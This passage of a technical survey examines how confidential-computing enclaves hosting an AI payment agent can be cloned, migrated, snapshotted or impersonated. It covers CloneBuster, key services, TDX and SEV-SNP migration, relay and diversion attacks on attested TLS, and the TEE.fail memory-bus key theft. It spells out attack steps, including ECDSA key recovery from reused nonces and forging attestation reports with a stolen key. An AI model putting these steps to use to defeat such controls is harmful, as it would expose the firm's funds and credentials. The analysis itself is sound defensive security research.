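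But the miner can give the same job to k clones. Each draws its own number, and the miner submits the best one. If a single enclave wins with probability p, all k lose with probability (1 − p)^k, so the miner's chance of at least one win is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 65%. The miner has to run the job ten times to get these better odds, but the client needs only one result. The other nine runs are wasted, in a scheme that was meant to reward useful work.

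On the blockchain platform Ten, enclaves draw random numbers, and the one with the lowest number proposes the next batch of transactions. Operators pay a fee for each enclave they enrol, which should make it expensive to enter many. Wilde and colleagues enrolled one enclave on a local test network and then cloned it from its sealed keys, so one fee covered both copies. Against nine other enclaves, a single enclave would win 10% of draws, while ten clones would win 10 out of 19, or 53%.

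The payment agent is also partly random, because a language model's answer to the same question can vary from one run to the next. Suppose the model accepts a certain forged invoice 10% of the time, and the agent's code records rejected invoices to block resubmissions. The host can submit the forgery to ten clones, none of which has a record of the others' rejections. If their answers are independent, the chance that at least one pays is again 65%. In practice, copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain from cloning may be smaller.

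### Listening for a clone

The processor doesn't report whether a clone of an enclave is running, so Briongos and Soriente built CloneBuster, a tool that lets the enclave check for itself. It uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. All the cores share the largest cache, so one program's data can push out another's. Data still in the cache loads quickly, while data that has been pushed out has to come from main memory, which takes measurably longer.

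The cache is divided into many sets, each of which had 16 places on the test machine. CloneBuster fills 12 places in each of certain sets with its own data, then repeatedly reads the data back and times each read. A clone runs the same code and tries to fill 12 places in the same sets. Together they need 24 places in each set, so they keep pushing out each other's data, and both measure a run of slow reads. Filling 12 places rather than all 16 leaves some room for other programs, which reduces false alarms.

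A hostile operating system might try to keep two clones apart by placing their data in different cache sets. Ten bits of a memory address determine the set within each section of the cache. The enclave controls six of these bits and the operating system controls the other four. CloneBuster therefore fixes the six bits and monitors all 16 sets that the other four could select, so both clones use the same sets wherever the operating system places their data.

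For each test condition, Briongos and Soriente collected 100,000 measurements with a clone running and 100,000 without. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of clones detected. A perfect score is 1. On an otherwise idle machine, the F1 score was 0.906 with a single reading and 0.999 with 1,024 readings per decision. With a demanding video encoder running alongside, 1,024 readings gave 0.994. In tests of the attack on BI-SGX, the score reached 0.999 even with the video encoder running. CloneBuster slowed a set of cryptographic programs by about 5%.

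These scores are for single decisions, and an agent that runs all day makes many. At 1,024 readings per decision, the false alarm rate with other programs running was between 1% and 2%. Each such decision takes about an eighth of a millisecond by the reported timings, so continuous monitoring would produce at least 80 false alarms a second. Briongos and Soriente intend the tool to run only while the enclave executes critical code, such as the step between reading a counter and increasing it. The payment agent could run it while checking its total and signing an order, but a single alarm still wouldn't be enough reason to shut down permanently.

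CloneBuster is part of the enclave's code, so the measurement covers it. A bank that approves M therefore approves a program that checks for clones before it signs, and doesn't have to watch the cache itself. How useful this check is depends on the attacker. CloneBuster needs the processor's correct specifications to find the right cache sets, and a dishonest operator could supply false ones. Briongos and Soriente say they designed it for an attacker who has broken into the operating system, not for a malicious cloud provider. The payment agent's threat model includes both. The prototype also has no defence against an operating system that slows down the thread CloneBuster uses as a clock, although Briongos and Soriente believe they could add one.

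CloneBuster can detect only clones that share a cache with it, so it misses a copy on another machine. It may also miss a copy within one large server, where the processors share their sealing keys but each has its own cache. A clone on a different processor could open K without disturbing the original's data. Briongos and Soriente tested a machine with a single processor. CloneBuster also does not detect instances when each stops before the next starts. To prevent this, the enclave also needs protection against rollback, and Briongos and colleagues note that hardware counters are not available for SGX in the cloud.

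Some services need several copies, for speed or as a reserve. CloneBuster can permit this if each instance fills fewer places. If each fills six, two instances fit into a set of 16 places, and a third triggers the alarm. In tests that allowed between two and five instances, with 256 readings per decision, F1 scores were about 0.99 on an idle machine and fell to 0.93 in the worst case with other programs running. With 16 or 32 readings per decision, scores were between 0.97 and 0.99 on an idle machine, and the worst score was 0.92.

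### When clones do no harm

The firm needs to lose no more than 100 dollars a day, and the bank can enforce this limit even if the agent has clones, by keeping the daily total for K itself. Suppose ten clones each send orders for 100 dollars. The bank executes the first 100 dollars' worth and refuses the rest, whichever clone signed them. The clones can still waste the bank's time, but they can't exceed the limit. Each order also needs the invoice's number, so that the bank can reject a second payment of the same invoice by a clone that doesn't know about the first.

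Wilde and colleagues describe designs that already work this way. Tesseract, a cryptocurrency exchange, has its customers encrypt their deposits under a key that the enclave holds only in memory, so a clone can't decrypt them. If the enclave crashes, the key is lost, but the deposits return to their owners automatically when a time limit expires. Another platform runs a mixer, which shuffles transactions to hide who paid whom, and Wilde and colleagues see no advantage there for a host that runs several copies.

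Having the bank enforce a spending limit is better than trying to prove that only one agent exists. This depends on a party outside the enclave that sees every use of the credential and can enforce the rule. The bank can limit amounts because it sees them, but it doesn't see the invoices that the agent rejected, so the host can still show a forged invoice to ten clones until one of them accepts it. The bank's limit then caps the loss at 100 dollars a day, but the money may go to the forger. Other rules are applied entirely inside the enclave, so no outside party can enforce them. For example, a password manager may lock itself after five wrong guesses, but an attacker with 200 clones gets 1,000 guesses.

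## How enclaves and their keys are replicated across machines

Sealing confines the payment agent's clones to one machine, but cloud customers don't choose the processor that runs their code. Andrade, Silva and Correia point out that an enclave may later run on a processor that can't open its sealed data. An operator can avoid this by fetching the credential from a key service, moving the running virtual machine with the credential in its memory, or saving the virtual machine and restoring it elsewhere.

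### Keys that replicas share

Enclaves on several machines can share data by encrypting it under a common key rather than one that depends on a single processor's secret. The enclaves attest to one another and agree on the key, and each seals a copy to its own processor. When a new machine joins, an existing member checks its attestation and sends it the key.

A key service does the same job centrally. One example is part of dstack, a framework for running containers (applications packaged with their libraries) in confidential VMs. *Dstack* (2025) lists independence from any one vendor among the framework's aims, along with moving applications between different kinds of TEE. Hardware-bound encryption would prevent such moves, so dstack replaces it with the key service, according to Phala, which hosts applications on dstack. An application gets its key as follows:

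1. The key service, which itself runs in a TEE, generates a root key.
2. The application's confidential VM starts and records a hash of the application's configuration in one of its run-time registers. zkSecurity, which audited dstack, notes that this happens before the VM receives any keys.
3. The key service checks the VM's attestation and looks for its measurement in a list of approved programs on a blockchain.
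4. The service derives the application's key and sends it to the VM over an encrypted connection.

Phala's *Key Management Protocol* gives the inputs to the derivation:

application key = F(root key, deployer's identity, application's measurement)

This formula uses the root key where the sealing formula used the chip's secret. Nothing in it depends on the machine or the instance, so ten replicas on ten machines receive the same key. Phala's customers can create replicas with a single request, which Phala says "Clones a CVM to a target node". If the customer names no target, the clone goes on the original's node.

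A shared key makes it easy to replace a failed server. It also lets the firm add a second instance when invoices arrive faster than one can process them, and nothing is lost when the provider retires old hardware.

It is hard for the firm to stop only one replica. According to Phala's *KMS and key delivery*, operators can withdraw a program's approval on the blockchain or rotate the key by changing the inputs to the derivation. Withdrawing approval affects every replica, because approval belongs to a measurement, which all replicas share. It also doesn't erase a key that a running replica already has in memory. Rotating the key doesn't single out a replica either, because every approved one can fetch the new key.

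Updates cause a different problem. *Portrait of a TEE*, a post on a Flashbots forum, notes that if the derivation uses the measurement taken at start-up, each combination of image and firmware gets its own key, so an update to either changes the key. The post also discusses smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, as another way to identify an application. If an identity survives updates, the bank must also trust whoever approves the next version, as with sealing to the developer's identity.

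AWS's key service offers similar choices. Its keys usually stay in one region, but customers can create multi-region keys and let other accounts use their keys, as Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) explains. If a customer writes no key policy, AWS applies a default that it says gives the owning account full access, including decryption. Unless the customer adds attestation conditions, the credential is not limited to enclaves.

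Replicas can also share a key by accident. Containment Chamber's *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal* describes two clusters, A and B, whose enclaves run the same image under the same role. Cluster B can then decrypt cluster A's secret, because its attestation meets the same policy. The project fixes this by giving each cluster its own role. The separation then depends on a role name that an administrator assigns, and the enclaves within each cluster still share its secret. The example policy also accepts both the current and the previous image, so two versions of the program can hold the secret at once.

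### Live migration on TDX

A replica from a key service starts with empty memory. In live migration, the provider moves a running virtual machine and everything in its memory to another server, so that it can repair the first server or spread the load. The pause is usually short enough that network connections survive, and the software inside receives no notification of the move.

Intel (2026) describes the procedure for TDX in a draft specification. On each server, Intel software called the TDX module manages the confidential VMs and enforces the rules against the host. A migration enclave on each server determines whether the other server is acceptable. The host starts each step and transfers the encrypted data.

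1. When the host builds the agent's VM, it marks the VM as migratable and binds a migration enclave to it. The attestation report shows both facts.
2. The two migration enclaves check each other's attestation, set up an encrypted connection and apply their migration policy.
3. Each TDX module generates a fresh 256-bit session key, one for each direction of traffic. The migration enclaves exchange these keys.
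4. The source's module encrypts the VM's memory page by page while the agent keeps running. If the agent changes a page that has already gone out, the host must send that page again.
5. The host pauses the VM. The source's module now refuses to run it and exports the contents of its processor registers.
6. The module checks that the latest version of every exported page has gone out. It then issues a start token, a message authenticated with the session key.
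7. The destination's module checks the start token. The host commits the migration, and the agent continues on the destination.

If the migration fails between the start token and the commit, the host can abort it at the destination. The module there permanently blocks the new VM from running and issues an abort token, which lets the source resume.

| Stage | Source | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Copying memory | May run | Can't run without a start token |
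| Paused, no start token yet | Stopped, but the host can cancel and resume | Can't run without a start token |
| Start token issued | Can't run without an abort token | Can't run before the commit |
| Committed | Can't resume, because no abort token can now exist | May run |
| Aborted at the destination | May run once it has the abort token | Can never run |

In no row can both sides run. The source stops before its module issues the start token, and the destination gives up its right to run before its module issues the abort token. After the commit, the destination's module no longer issues abort tokens. The host lacks the session keys, so it can't forge either token. It can withhold them, and then the agent might not run anywhere.

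This guarantee requires that only one destination has the session key. Intel warns that a migration enclave must never send the same key to more than one peer. If it did, the host could copy the encrypted pages and the start token to two servers, and both would accept them. The TDX module generates a new key each time the migration enclave reads one, so the enclave can comply by reading a new key for each peer. But the module doesn't monitor where the enclave sends the key.

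The bank therefore has to trust the processors, TDX modules and migration enclaves at both ends. Intel says that because a VM can move repeatedly, its trusted base effectively extends to the whole pool of servers it might move to. TDX does not prescribe a migration policy, and any vendor can write a migration enclave. Intel's own *MigTD* is sample code to show the concept.

In *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026) reviewed the TDX module for Google. Version 1.5, which introduced migration and other features, added 34,862 lines of code. They did not review the migration enclave because it "wasn't considered ready", although the rule about session keys depends on it.

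Swidowski and colleagues found a serious flaw in the module. A host could interrupt the import of a VM's settings, run an initialisation command that switched on debugging, and then resume the import. Debugging gave the host access to the decryption key, and through it to the VM's memory. The host could do this on a single server by starting a migration that it never finished, and could keep reading memory while the original VM ran. K would then be outside the enclave even though only one VM had ever run. Intel has fixed the flaw by blocking the initialisation command once an import has started. Until the fix is fully deployed, the researchers advise customers to check in the attestation report that migration is disabled.

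In an earlier review, *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*, Hania, Villard and colleagues (2024) found that a malicious migration enclave could help the host forge a VM's measurements. Intel fixed this flaw too.

Even a migration that works correctly can break K's binding to one machine, because K moves with the VM's memory and Intel does not require a new attestation afterwards. If the bank wants K to stay on an approved server, it has to refuse reports from migratable VMs.

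### Migration agents on SEV-SNP

AMD leaves more of the migration process to software it doesn't specify. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface* (Paradžik, Derek and Horvat, 2024) describes the migration agent as a confidential VM that enforces the migration policy and supplies other VMs with their root keys. Each VM has at most one migration agent, but one agent can manage many VMs. AMD does not specify how the agent behaves or how it sends a VM's protected state over the network. The agent's code therefore determines whether a VM arrives at one destination or two, and the bank would have to examine that code.

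A VM can open its old sealed files on a new server if the agent supplies the same root key there, because the VM can then derive the same sealing keys. The root key is meant to be unique to one VM, but if the agent gave it to two VMs with the same measurement and settings, both could open the same sealed copy of K.

The attestation report's REPORT_ID_MA field identifies the migration agent. IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft standard, suggests that this value can identify an instance that a migration agent has moved. But every VM under the same agent has the same value, so the bank can't use it to tell two copies apart. The bank can still use the field to refuse VMs whose agent it hasn't approved.

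Paradžik and colleagues modelled SEV-SNP's commands in Tamarin, a program that tries to prove a stated security property or find a sequence of steps that violates it. They tested nearly a hundred properties, and most held. The main weakness was that messages between a VM and AMD's firmware are not tied to a particular machine, which, combined with migration, allowed attacks on the integrity of attestation reports. Separately, because AMD says so little about migration agents, a cloud provider could convince a third party, such as a bank whose agent runs in a VM, that the VM was on a server with secure, current firmware when it was not.

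Paradžik and colleagues have shown these attacks only in their model. They could not try them on hardware because open-source tools did not yet fully support SEV-SNP migration. The model is based on revision 1.55 of the specification, from September 2023. By January 2025 AMD had reached revision 1.57, which kept the migration agent. A newer revision alone is not enough reason for a bank to assume the problem is gone, since the researchers found it hard to remove completely without giving up seamless migration.

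### Restoring one snapshot twice

A snapshot is a saved copy of the memory and processor state of a virtual machine (VM). The host of an ordinary VM can restore the same snapshot any number of times. Restoring a prepared machine is faster than setting one up, which is useful for hosting agents. A developer can also fork an agent in the middle of a task and let each copy try a different next step. Every copy starts with the same conversation, access tokens and keys.

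TDX migration requires both servers to be running during the move. Intel's *TDX Module TD Migration Spec* (2025) and the 2026 draft both list snapshots as unsupported. The host transfers the encrypted pages, so it can store them, but it can't decrypt them. To import them into a second VM, it would need a migration enclave to supply the old session key again.

Intel mentions that a VM could instead save and restore its own image. The software would have to encrypt the image under a key that is still available after a shutdown, such as a sealing key or one from a key service. The host could then copy the image and restore it twice, as it can with a sealed file. The image contains the VM's whole memory, so it would include even an instance key that the agent never sealed.

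AMD's firmware has supported snapshots in some form for longer. The developer guide *AMD Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* lists commands for "launching, snapshotting, migrating and debugging" encrypted VMs. On SEV-SNP, the host can save a VM to disk and resume it later, and the firmware protects the saved pages from reading and alteration. That protection alone would not stop the host from resuming the VM twice, since both restored copies can be unaltered.

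Duplicate snapshots can also expose a key, even if neither copy is designed to reveal it. Software usually computes random numbers from an internal state and adds fresh randomness to that state from time to time. Two copies of one snapshot start with the same state, so they can draw the same "random" numbers until one of them adds fresh randomness.

This is dangerous for ECDSA, a widely used signature method. Let d be the private key and h the hash of the message. For each signature, the signer draws a secret random number t and computes a public number r from it. The signature consists of r and

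s = (h + r·d) / t

with all arithmetic modulo a large fixed number. If two copies of the payment agent use the same t for different orders, with hashes h₁ and h₂, the two signatures also share r. Anyone who has both orders can then compute

t = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

d = (s₁·t − h₁) / r

A small example modulo 101 uses d = 7, t = 5 and r = 10. Hashes of 20 and 50 give s values of 18 and 24. An observer computes t = (20 − 50) / (18 − 24) = 5, and then the private key d = (18·5 − 20) / 10 = 7.

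Some signature methods avoid this by computing t from the private key and the message, so different messages give different values of t. With other methods, the agent must detect every restore and get fresh randomness from the processor before it signs anything.

### The payment agent on several machines

With a key service, the firm can exceed its daily limit even if no one attacks it. Suppose each instance keeps its total in memory. The first has paid 80 dollars when its server stops responding, so the firm's monitoring software starts a replacement elsewhere. The replacement receives K, starts from zero and can pay another 100 dollars, for a total of 180. If the first server only lost its connection to the monitoring software, the first instance is still running and can spend its remaining 20 dollars, for a total of 200. To prevent this, the firm has to limit the number of active replicas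 or make them share one total.

A correct live migration preserves the limit. An agent that has paid 60 dollars arrives on the new server with a total of 60 and can pay 40 more. If a faulty migration enclave lets it arrive on two servers, each copy can pay 40, so the day's spending reaches 140 dollars. The same overspending can happen after a correct migration if the agent left a sealed file containing K and the total of 60 on the old server. Although the tokens stop the old VM from resuming, the host can still start a new VM with measurement M, which can open that file.

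With snapshots, the loss depends on when the host saved the VM. If the host saved the agent in the morning with a total of zero and restores it five times, the copies can pay 500 dollars in a day. If K is an ECDSA key and two of the copies sign different orders with the same t, anyone who obtains both orders can calculate K's private half. That person can then sign an order for 5,000 dollars on a laptop, without an enclave.

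## Relayed reports and stolen attestation keys

The copies of the payment agent so far ran in genuine enclaves, and each sent its own attestation report. But a valid report can also come from the wrong machine. If the firm or the bank accepts such a report, the agent's credentials may go to a program that has no spending limit and has never run in an enclave.

Suppose the firm wants to give the agent an access token for its accounting service. The firm opens an encrypted connection to the agent's server, checks the agent's report and sends the token. The firm is the relying party in this exchange.

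### Replay, diversion and relay

Sardar (2026), in *Guidelines for Security Considerations of RATS*, a draft submitted to the IETF, distinguishes three attacks on such an exchange. In a replay attack, the host reuses an old report:

1. In March, the agent's enclave produces a report, and the host keeps a copy.
2. In June, the host switches the machine to older firmware with a known flaw.
3. The firm connects and asks for a report.
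4. The host sends the March report, which lists the repaired firmware.

The firm can prevent this with a nonce, as the bank does when it registers K.

In a diversion attack, the connection goes to a different machine, which produces its own report:

1. The firm opens a connection to its agent on server A.
2. An attacker on the network steers the connection to server B, where another enclave with measurement M is running.
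3. The enclave on server B produces a report with the firm's nonce.
4. The report passes every check, and the firm sends the token to server B.

In a relay attack, the connection ends at a computer that can't produce a report, so the attacker gets one elsewhere:

1. The firm's connection ends at the attacker's ordinary computer.
2. The attacker forwards the firm's nonce to the genuine agent.
3. The agent's enclave produces a report with that nonce.
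4. The attacker passes the report to the firm as its own.
5. The firm sends the token to the attacker's computer.

A nonce doesn't prevent diversion or relay, since the report is fresh in both. After the diversion above, the token is in an enclave that runs approved code, though it may be a clone that the host started for this purpose. But after the relay, the attacker can read the token and use it without limit. The firm may not notice. As *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out, the attacker can pass each request to the genuine service and return its answers, so the client gets the results it expected.

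Relaying threatens the agent's signing key K less than it threatens the token. When the agent registers K, the host already carries the report to the bank. An attacker gains nothing by sending the report another way, because the bank then accepts only orders signed with K, and K's private half is still in the enclave. Relaying is dangerous when the relying party sends a secret over the connection or trusts whatever arrives on it.

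### How attestation fits into TLS

In ordinary TLS, the server's certificate confirms its name, such as a web address, but shows nothing about the software there. Attested TLS is meant to supply the missing part. To see where the report goes, it helps to know how a connection in TLS 1.3, the current version, begins. This opening exchange is the handshake:

1. The client picks a secret number x and sends a public value, g^x, along with a random number.
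2. The server picks a secret number y and answers with g^y. Both sides can now compute the shared secret g^xy. An eavesdropper who has seen only g^x and g^y can't.
3. From the shared secret and the messages so far, both sides compute a handshake traffic key, which encrypts the rest of the handshake.
4. The server sends its certificate, a signature over the messages so far, and a closing check value called Finished.
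5. Both sides compute the application traffic key from the shared secret and all messages up to the server's Finished. This key protects the actual data, such as the firm's token.

RA-TLS, an Intel design, creates the report before the handshake. The enclave generates a temporary key pair, puts the hash of the public key in the report data, and puts the report in an extension field of a standard certificate. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes and builds on this method. The enclave signs the certificate itself, so no outside authority confirms a name. TLS-a, a later proposal to the IETF, creates the report during the handshake. The client sends a nonce in its first message, and the report covers both the nonce and the temporary public key.

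### What the formal analysis found

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed both designs with ProVerif, a program similar to Tamarin. In the model, the enclave is the TLS server and the client checks the evidence itself. According to *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025), the attacker may obtain the server's long-term key, its temporary key or a machine's attestation key, and may exploit weak cryptography. The model assumes that the client knows the correct reference measurements and public keys. It leaves out changes to the enclave after the report.

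| Security goal | RA-TLS (interoperable version) | TLS-a |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered the evidence | Holds | Holds |
| The evidence is fresh | Fails | Holds |
| The attestation, temporary and client traffic keys are protected | Holds | Holds |
| The client has reached the intended server | Fails | Fails |
| The evidence belongs to this connection | Fails | Fails |
| Both sides agree on all parameters | Fails | Fails |

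The goals about keys hold only as long as the keys don't leak, since no protocol can protect a key the attacker already has.

The failure to authenticate the server leads to two diversion attacks, which Sardar had described on an IETF mailing list in February 2025. In the first, a client trying to reach Deutsche Bank's website learns that the machine at the other end runs the expected software, but not that the machine belongs to Deutsche Bank. This attack works even if every processor is flawless. The second requires one stolen attestation key, from any machine whose certificate is still valid. The attacker diverts the connection to its own server, runs any program there, and signs a report containing the measurement the client expects. If the thief is the machine's own operator, nobody else may learn that the key needs to be revoked.

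Both attacks are possible because these protocols replace the server's named certificate with a report. Sardar recommends requiring the certificate as well as the report. An attacker would then need the private key for the server's certificate, so breaking some other machine would no longer be enough.

That raises the question, which Sardar left open, of who gives an enclave its named key and how the key gets inside. For the payment agent, the answer determines how many copies can use the name. If an operator sends the same named key to ten replicas, the client can't tell them apart by their certificates either.

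Sardar also reports tests of five repairs to TLS-a. One adds a second signature to the handshake, so the server proves it holds both its named key and its temporary key. All five restored server authentication and agreement on the parameters. Only one tied the evidence to the shared secret and the handshake traffic key, and none tied it to the application traffic key.

### Why a report made during the handshake comes too early

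Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, looked for relay attacks on a version in which diversion was already fixed. They tested seven choices of what the enclave puts in the report data: the client's TLS nonce, a separate attestation nonce, a value called the early exporter, the server's public key, and three combinations. Using ProVerif, they found a relay attack on each.

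If the report data contains only a nonce, the attacker can forward the nonce and needs no stolen key. The early exporter helps little. When the client and server share no key beforehand, its value depends only on the client's first message, so it contains nothing the attacker lacks.

Including a public key in the report data makes the attack harder, because the attacker also needs a copy of the enclave's temporary private key. With that copy, the attacker can answer the client's key exchange, present the genuine agent's report and sign the handshake. The client then shares traffic keys with the attacker.

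Sardar and colleagues defend the assumption that the temporary key has leaked. Although an enclave has already failed in one respect if an attacker can take keys out of it, they answer that a leak need not involve broken hardware, since an operator may have supplied the key from outside or the agent's code may have a bug. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), by Sardar, Dubeyko and a larger group of co-authors, adds cloned or rolled-back random number generators, the same danger that arises when a host restores one snapshot twice. It also cites a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make an instruction return poor random numbers while signalling success. The report would be valid in all these cases, because the hardware signs the report data without checking how the enclave obtained its key or who else has it.

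Designers could try to put a secret from the connection into the report. The difficulty is which one:

| Secret | What both sides compute it from | Can a report in the server's certificate message depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared secret | g^x and g^y | Yes |
| Handshake traffic key | Shared secret and the two opening messages | Yes |
| Application traffic key | Shared secret and all messages up to the server's Finished | No, because the report is in one of those messages |

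The enclave can't include a value derived from the application traffic key in its report, because that key depends on the finished report. The handshake traffic key is available in time, but it doesn't protect the token. The two sides also compute it before the client has authenticated the server, so the report would be tied to a connection with an unknown party.

### Affected products

This flaw, listed in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2026-33697, affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, on both TDX and SEV-SNP. According to Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), the attacker must extract the temporary TLS key. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) adds that no complete workaround exists, although up-to-date firmware, strict attestation policies and certificates for both sides from an outside authority reduce the risk.

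The researchers told the vendor in October 2025, and the catalogue published the entry in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. In July, Edgeless Systems published an advisory for Contrast, whose combination of a nonce and a public key is one of the seven choices that failed. In September, another vendor, Privasys, switched to attestation after the handshake. According to Sardar and colleagues' analysis that month, Contrast and Meta's AI system were still vulnerable.

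The list of 14 published advisories and catalogue entries, with severity scores up to the critical range, overstates the number of separate flaws, because three of the entries describe the same Cocos AI flaw in different catalogues. The most severe entry concerns policies in Contrast that fail to detect some substituted software images, which has little to do with the timing of a report.

They also compare the 7.5 with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for other attacks on confidential computing, including BadRAM, Staleus, BreakFAST and Fabricked, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links. Their comparison has no score for TEE.fail, which lets people forge reports outright, because the chip makers chose to exclude physical attacks. Customers therefore can't infer from the missing score how much damage the attack could do.

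### Attesting after the handshake

The proposed remedy is to wait until the connection is complete. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, describe the procedure:

1. The two sides complete an ordinary TLS handshake.
2. The relying party sends a request that contains a fresh nonce.
3. The enclave uses the TLS exporter, a function that derives further secrets from a finished connection, to compute e = Exporter("Attestation", request context, 32 bytes). The request context contains the nonce.
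4. The enclave computes b = Hash(public key, e) and requests an attestation report that contains b.
5. It sends the report together with a certificate for the public key and a signature by the matching private key.
6. The relying party computes b from its own end of the connection and compares the two values.

An attacker in the middle has separate connections to the firm and to the genuine agent, and the two connections have different values of e. A forwarded report therefore contains the wrong b, and the firm refuses to send the token. This holds even if the attacker has copied the temporary key, as long as the agent's enclave only puts values from its own connections into reports.

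The draft works in both directions, so a bank can also ask for a report when the agent connects to it as a client. The firm or the bank can ask again later on the same connection, which isn't possible when the report is made in the handshake. The draft also requires the ordinary certificate checks and forbids substituting the report for them. Those checks are needed against diversion, because an attacker with a stolen attestation key who holds the other end of the connection can compute the right b and sign a report containing it, but can't present a valid certificate for the firm's server.

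Sardar knew of no attack on this method in April 2026, but a formal proof was still in progress. The earlier designs also looked sound until somebody modelled them, so the lack of known attacks is modest evidence that the method is secure.

### Is the hardware at fault?

Some press coverage presented the relay attacks as a collapse of confidential computing. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replies that the researchers broke one way of combining a report with a connection. The processors still isolate their enclaves, and the reports are still genuine. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, but the ProVerif results support him on this point. The relay attacks work even with perfect hardware, and moving the report to after the handshake requires no hardware change.

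Van Lare instead recommends that a service attest the enclaves before they connect and send a shared secret to those that pass. The enclaves then use this secret to set up their connections. An attacker who relays a report doesn't have the secret, so they can't join. Sending the secret safely still requires a key that the report covers, as in the exchange with AWS's key service.

He also writes that diversion becomes impossible, because an impostor with identical software "could not attest". That doesn't follow, because identical software in a genuine enclave has measurement M and passes attestation. The service therefore gives it the secret too, unless the policy requires more than M.

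His claim that the research assumes sound hardware is also only partly right. It is true of the relay attacks, but one of the two diversion attacks begins with an attestation key stolen from a processor.

### The state of the standard

The IETF set up the SEAT working group to standardise how attestation is combined with secure connections. At its March 2026 meeting, seven participants said they had read the latest draft on attestation during the handshake and 19 said they had not, according to the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting*. In July, the TLS-a draft's authors withdrew it. A successor adds a second report after the handshake, for later checks. Sardar and colleagues reply that if the later report is needed anyway, the earlier one only adds complexity.

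The group hadn't chosen a protocol by autumn. IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* lists only one adopted document, on security goals and use cases. The successor to TLS-a and the post-handshake draft both had new versions in September 2026 but were still proposals by individuals. The two sides work together, since four of the successor's five authors are also working with Sardar on the post-handshake draft. A firm that sets up an agent now has to choose a protocol without a finished standard.

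### Reading keys from the memory bus

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed how to steal the keys that make reports believable. They built an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot, to observe the traffic between processor and memory. Earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost about 170,000 dollars, but theirs cost under 1,000 dollars, using second-hand parts and simple soldering tools. It was the first attack of this kind on DDR5, the memory in current servers. The attacker also needs control of the operating system, which a machine's operator already has.

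Data on the memory bus is encrypted deterministically, so the same data at the same address gives the same encrypted bytes as long as the encryption key stays the same. An observer can therefore recognise when a value recurs without decrypting it. While a processor computes a signature, the pattern of recurring values can reveal the signing key.

On Intel machines, Chuang and colleagues recovered the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. The machines had all current updates, and Intel's verification rated them as fully trusted. With this key the team could certify attestation keys of their own, outside any enclave, and sign SGX or TDX reports with any content. They tried the consequences on systems in use:

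- On BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain, a dishonest operator could extract secret settings and trade ahead of users without detection.
- On dstack, the framework whose key service gives replicas a common key, they broke the protection of every application that relies on TDX.
- They presented an attestation for Nvidia's confidential computing from a different computer as their own, and ran a front end for a language model outside any TEE while it passed attestation.
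- On Secret, a blockchain for private contracts, all validators share one master key. The team took a private key straight from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without touching the attestation system.

The attack on Secret would still work if Intel hid its attestation keys perfectly. AMD's processors are also affected. Zen 5 chips prevent the hypervisor from seeing a confidential VM's encrypted memory, but that encrypted data is still visible on the bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a widely used cryptographic library in such a VM. If the payment agent signs its orders with that library, someone with access to the server might obtain K itself.

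Two other attacks from 2025, Battering RAM and WireTap, also use interposers but work only on the older DDR4 memory (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). Besides observing the memory, Battering RAM interferes with it by making several addresses lead to the same physical location.

### Whose problem is physical access?

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that chip makers intend memory encryption to stop passive physical attacks, such as removing a memory module and reading what remains on it, but exclude tampering with a running machine from their threat model. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that enclaves are supposed to secure against.

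Who is right depends on who has the machine. In a large cloud company's data centre, an attacker must get past locks and staff, and the company risks its business if it mounts the attack itself. On many blockchain networks, anyone can join with a server at home by presenting a valid report. On those networks, the chip makers' exclusion removes the main protection users were counting on. The payment agent's threat model includes the operator of the machine, so the firm has to specify which kind of operator it means.

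Sakurai judged in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Older PC chips with SGX had encryption that varied with every write, but they protected at most 512 megabytes, compared with up to a terabyte on servers. Sakurai writes that Intel dropped the older design partly for performance reasons.

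### What a stolen key allows

With a stolen Intel key, an attacker can run a modified payment agent on a laptop and register it with the bank. The attacker generates a key pair, hashes the public key with the bank's nonce, and writes a report with that hash as report data. The attacker sets the other fields to show measurement M, current firmware and debugging off, then signs the report with the stolen key. The signature is valid, so if the bank relies on attestation alone, it registers the attacker's public key as the agent's.

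This is worse than cloning, because each clone still enforces its own 100-dollar limit, while the program on the laptop has no limit and can empty the account with one order. A key service that releases K to anything with measurement M would also send K to the laptop.

The attacker also writes the values that distinguish one instance from another, so those values can't be trusted. The same laptop can appear as one instance or a thousand, each with its own instance key. Binding the report to an established TLS connection doesn't help either, because the laptop is the real endpoint of that connection.

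The chip identifier is harder to change, because it is in Intel's certificate for the stolen key and the attacker can't forge Intel's signature. Every report forged with that key can therefore be traced to the processor the key came from. If the bank accepts reports only from machines it has reason to trust, the attacker has to steal a key from one of those.

### Endorsing machines

Several schemes provide such a list of trusted machines or an equivalent. They differ in who draws it up and how the relying party checks it.

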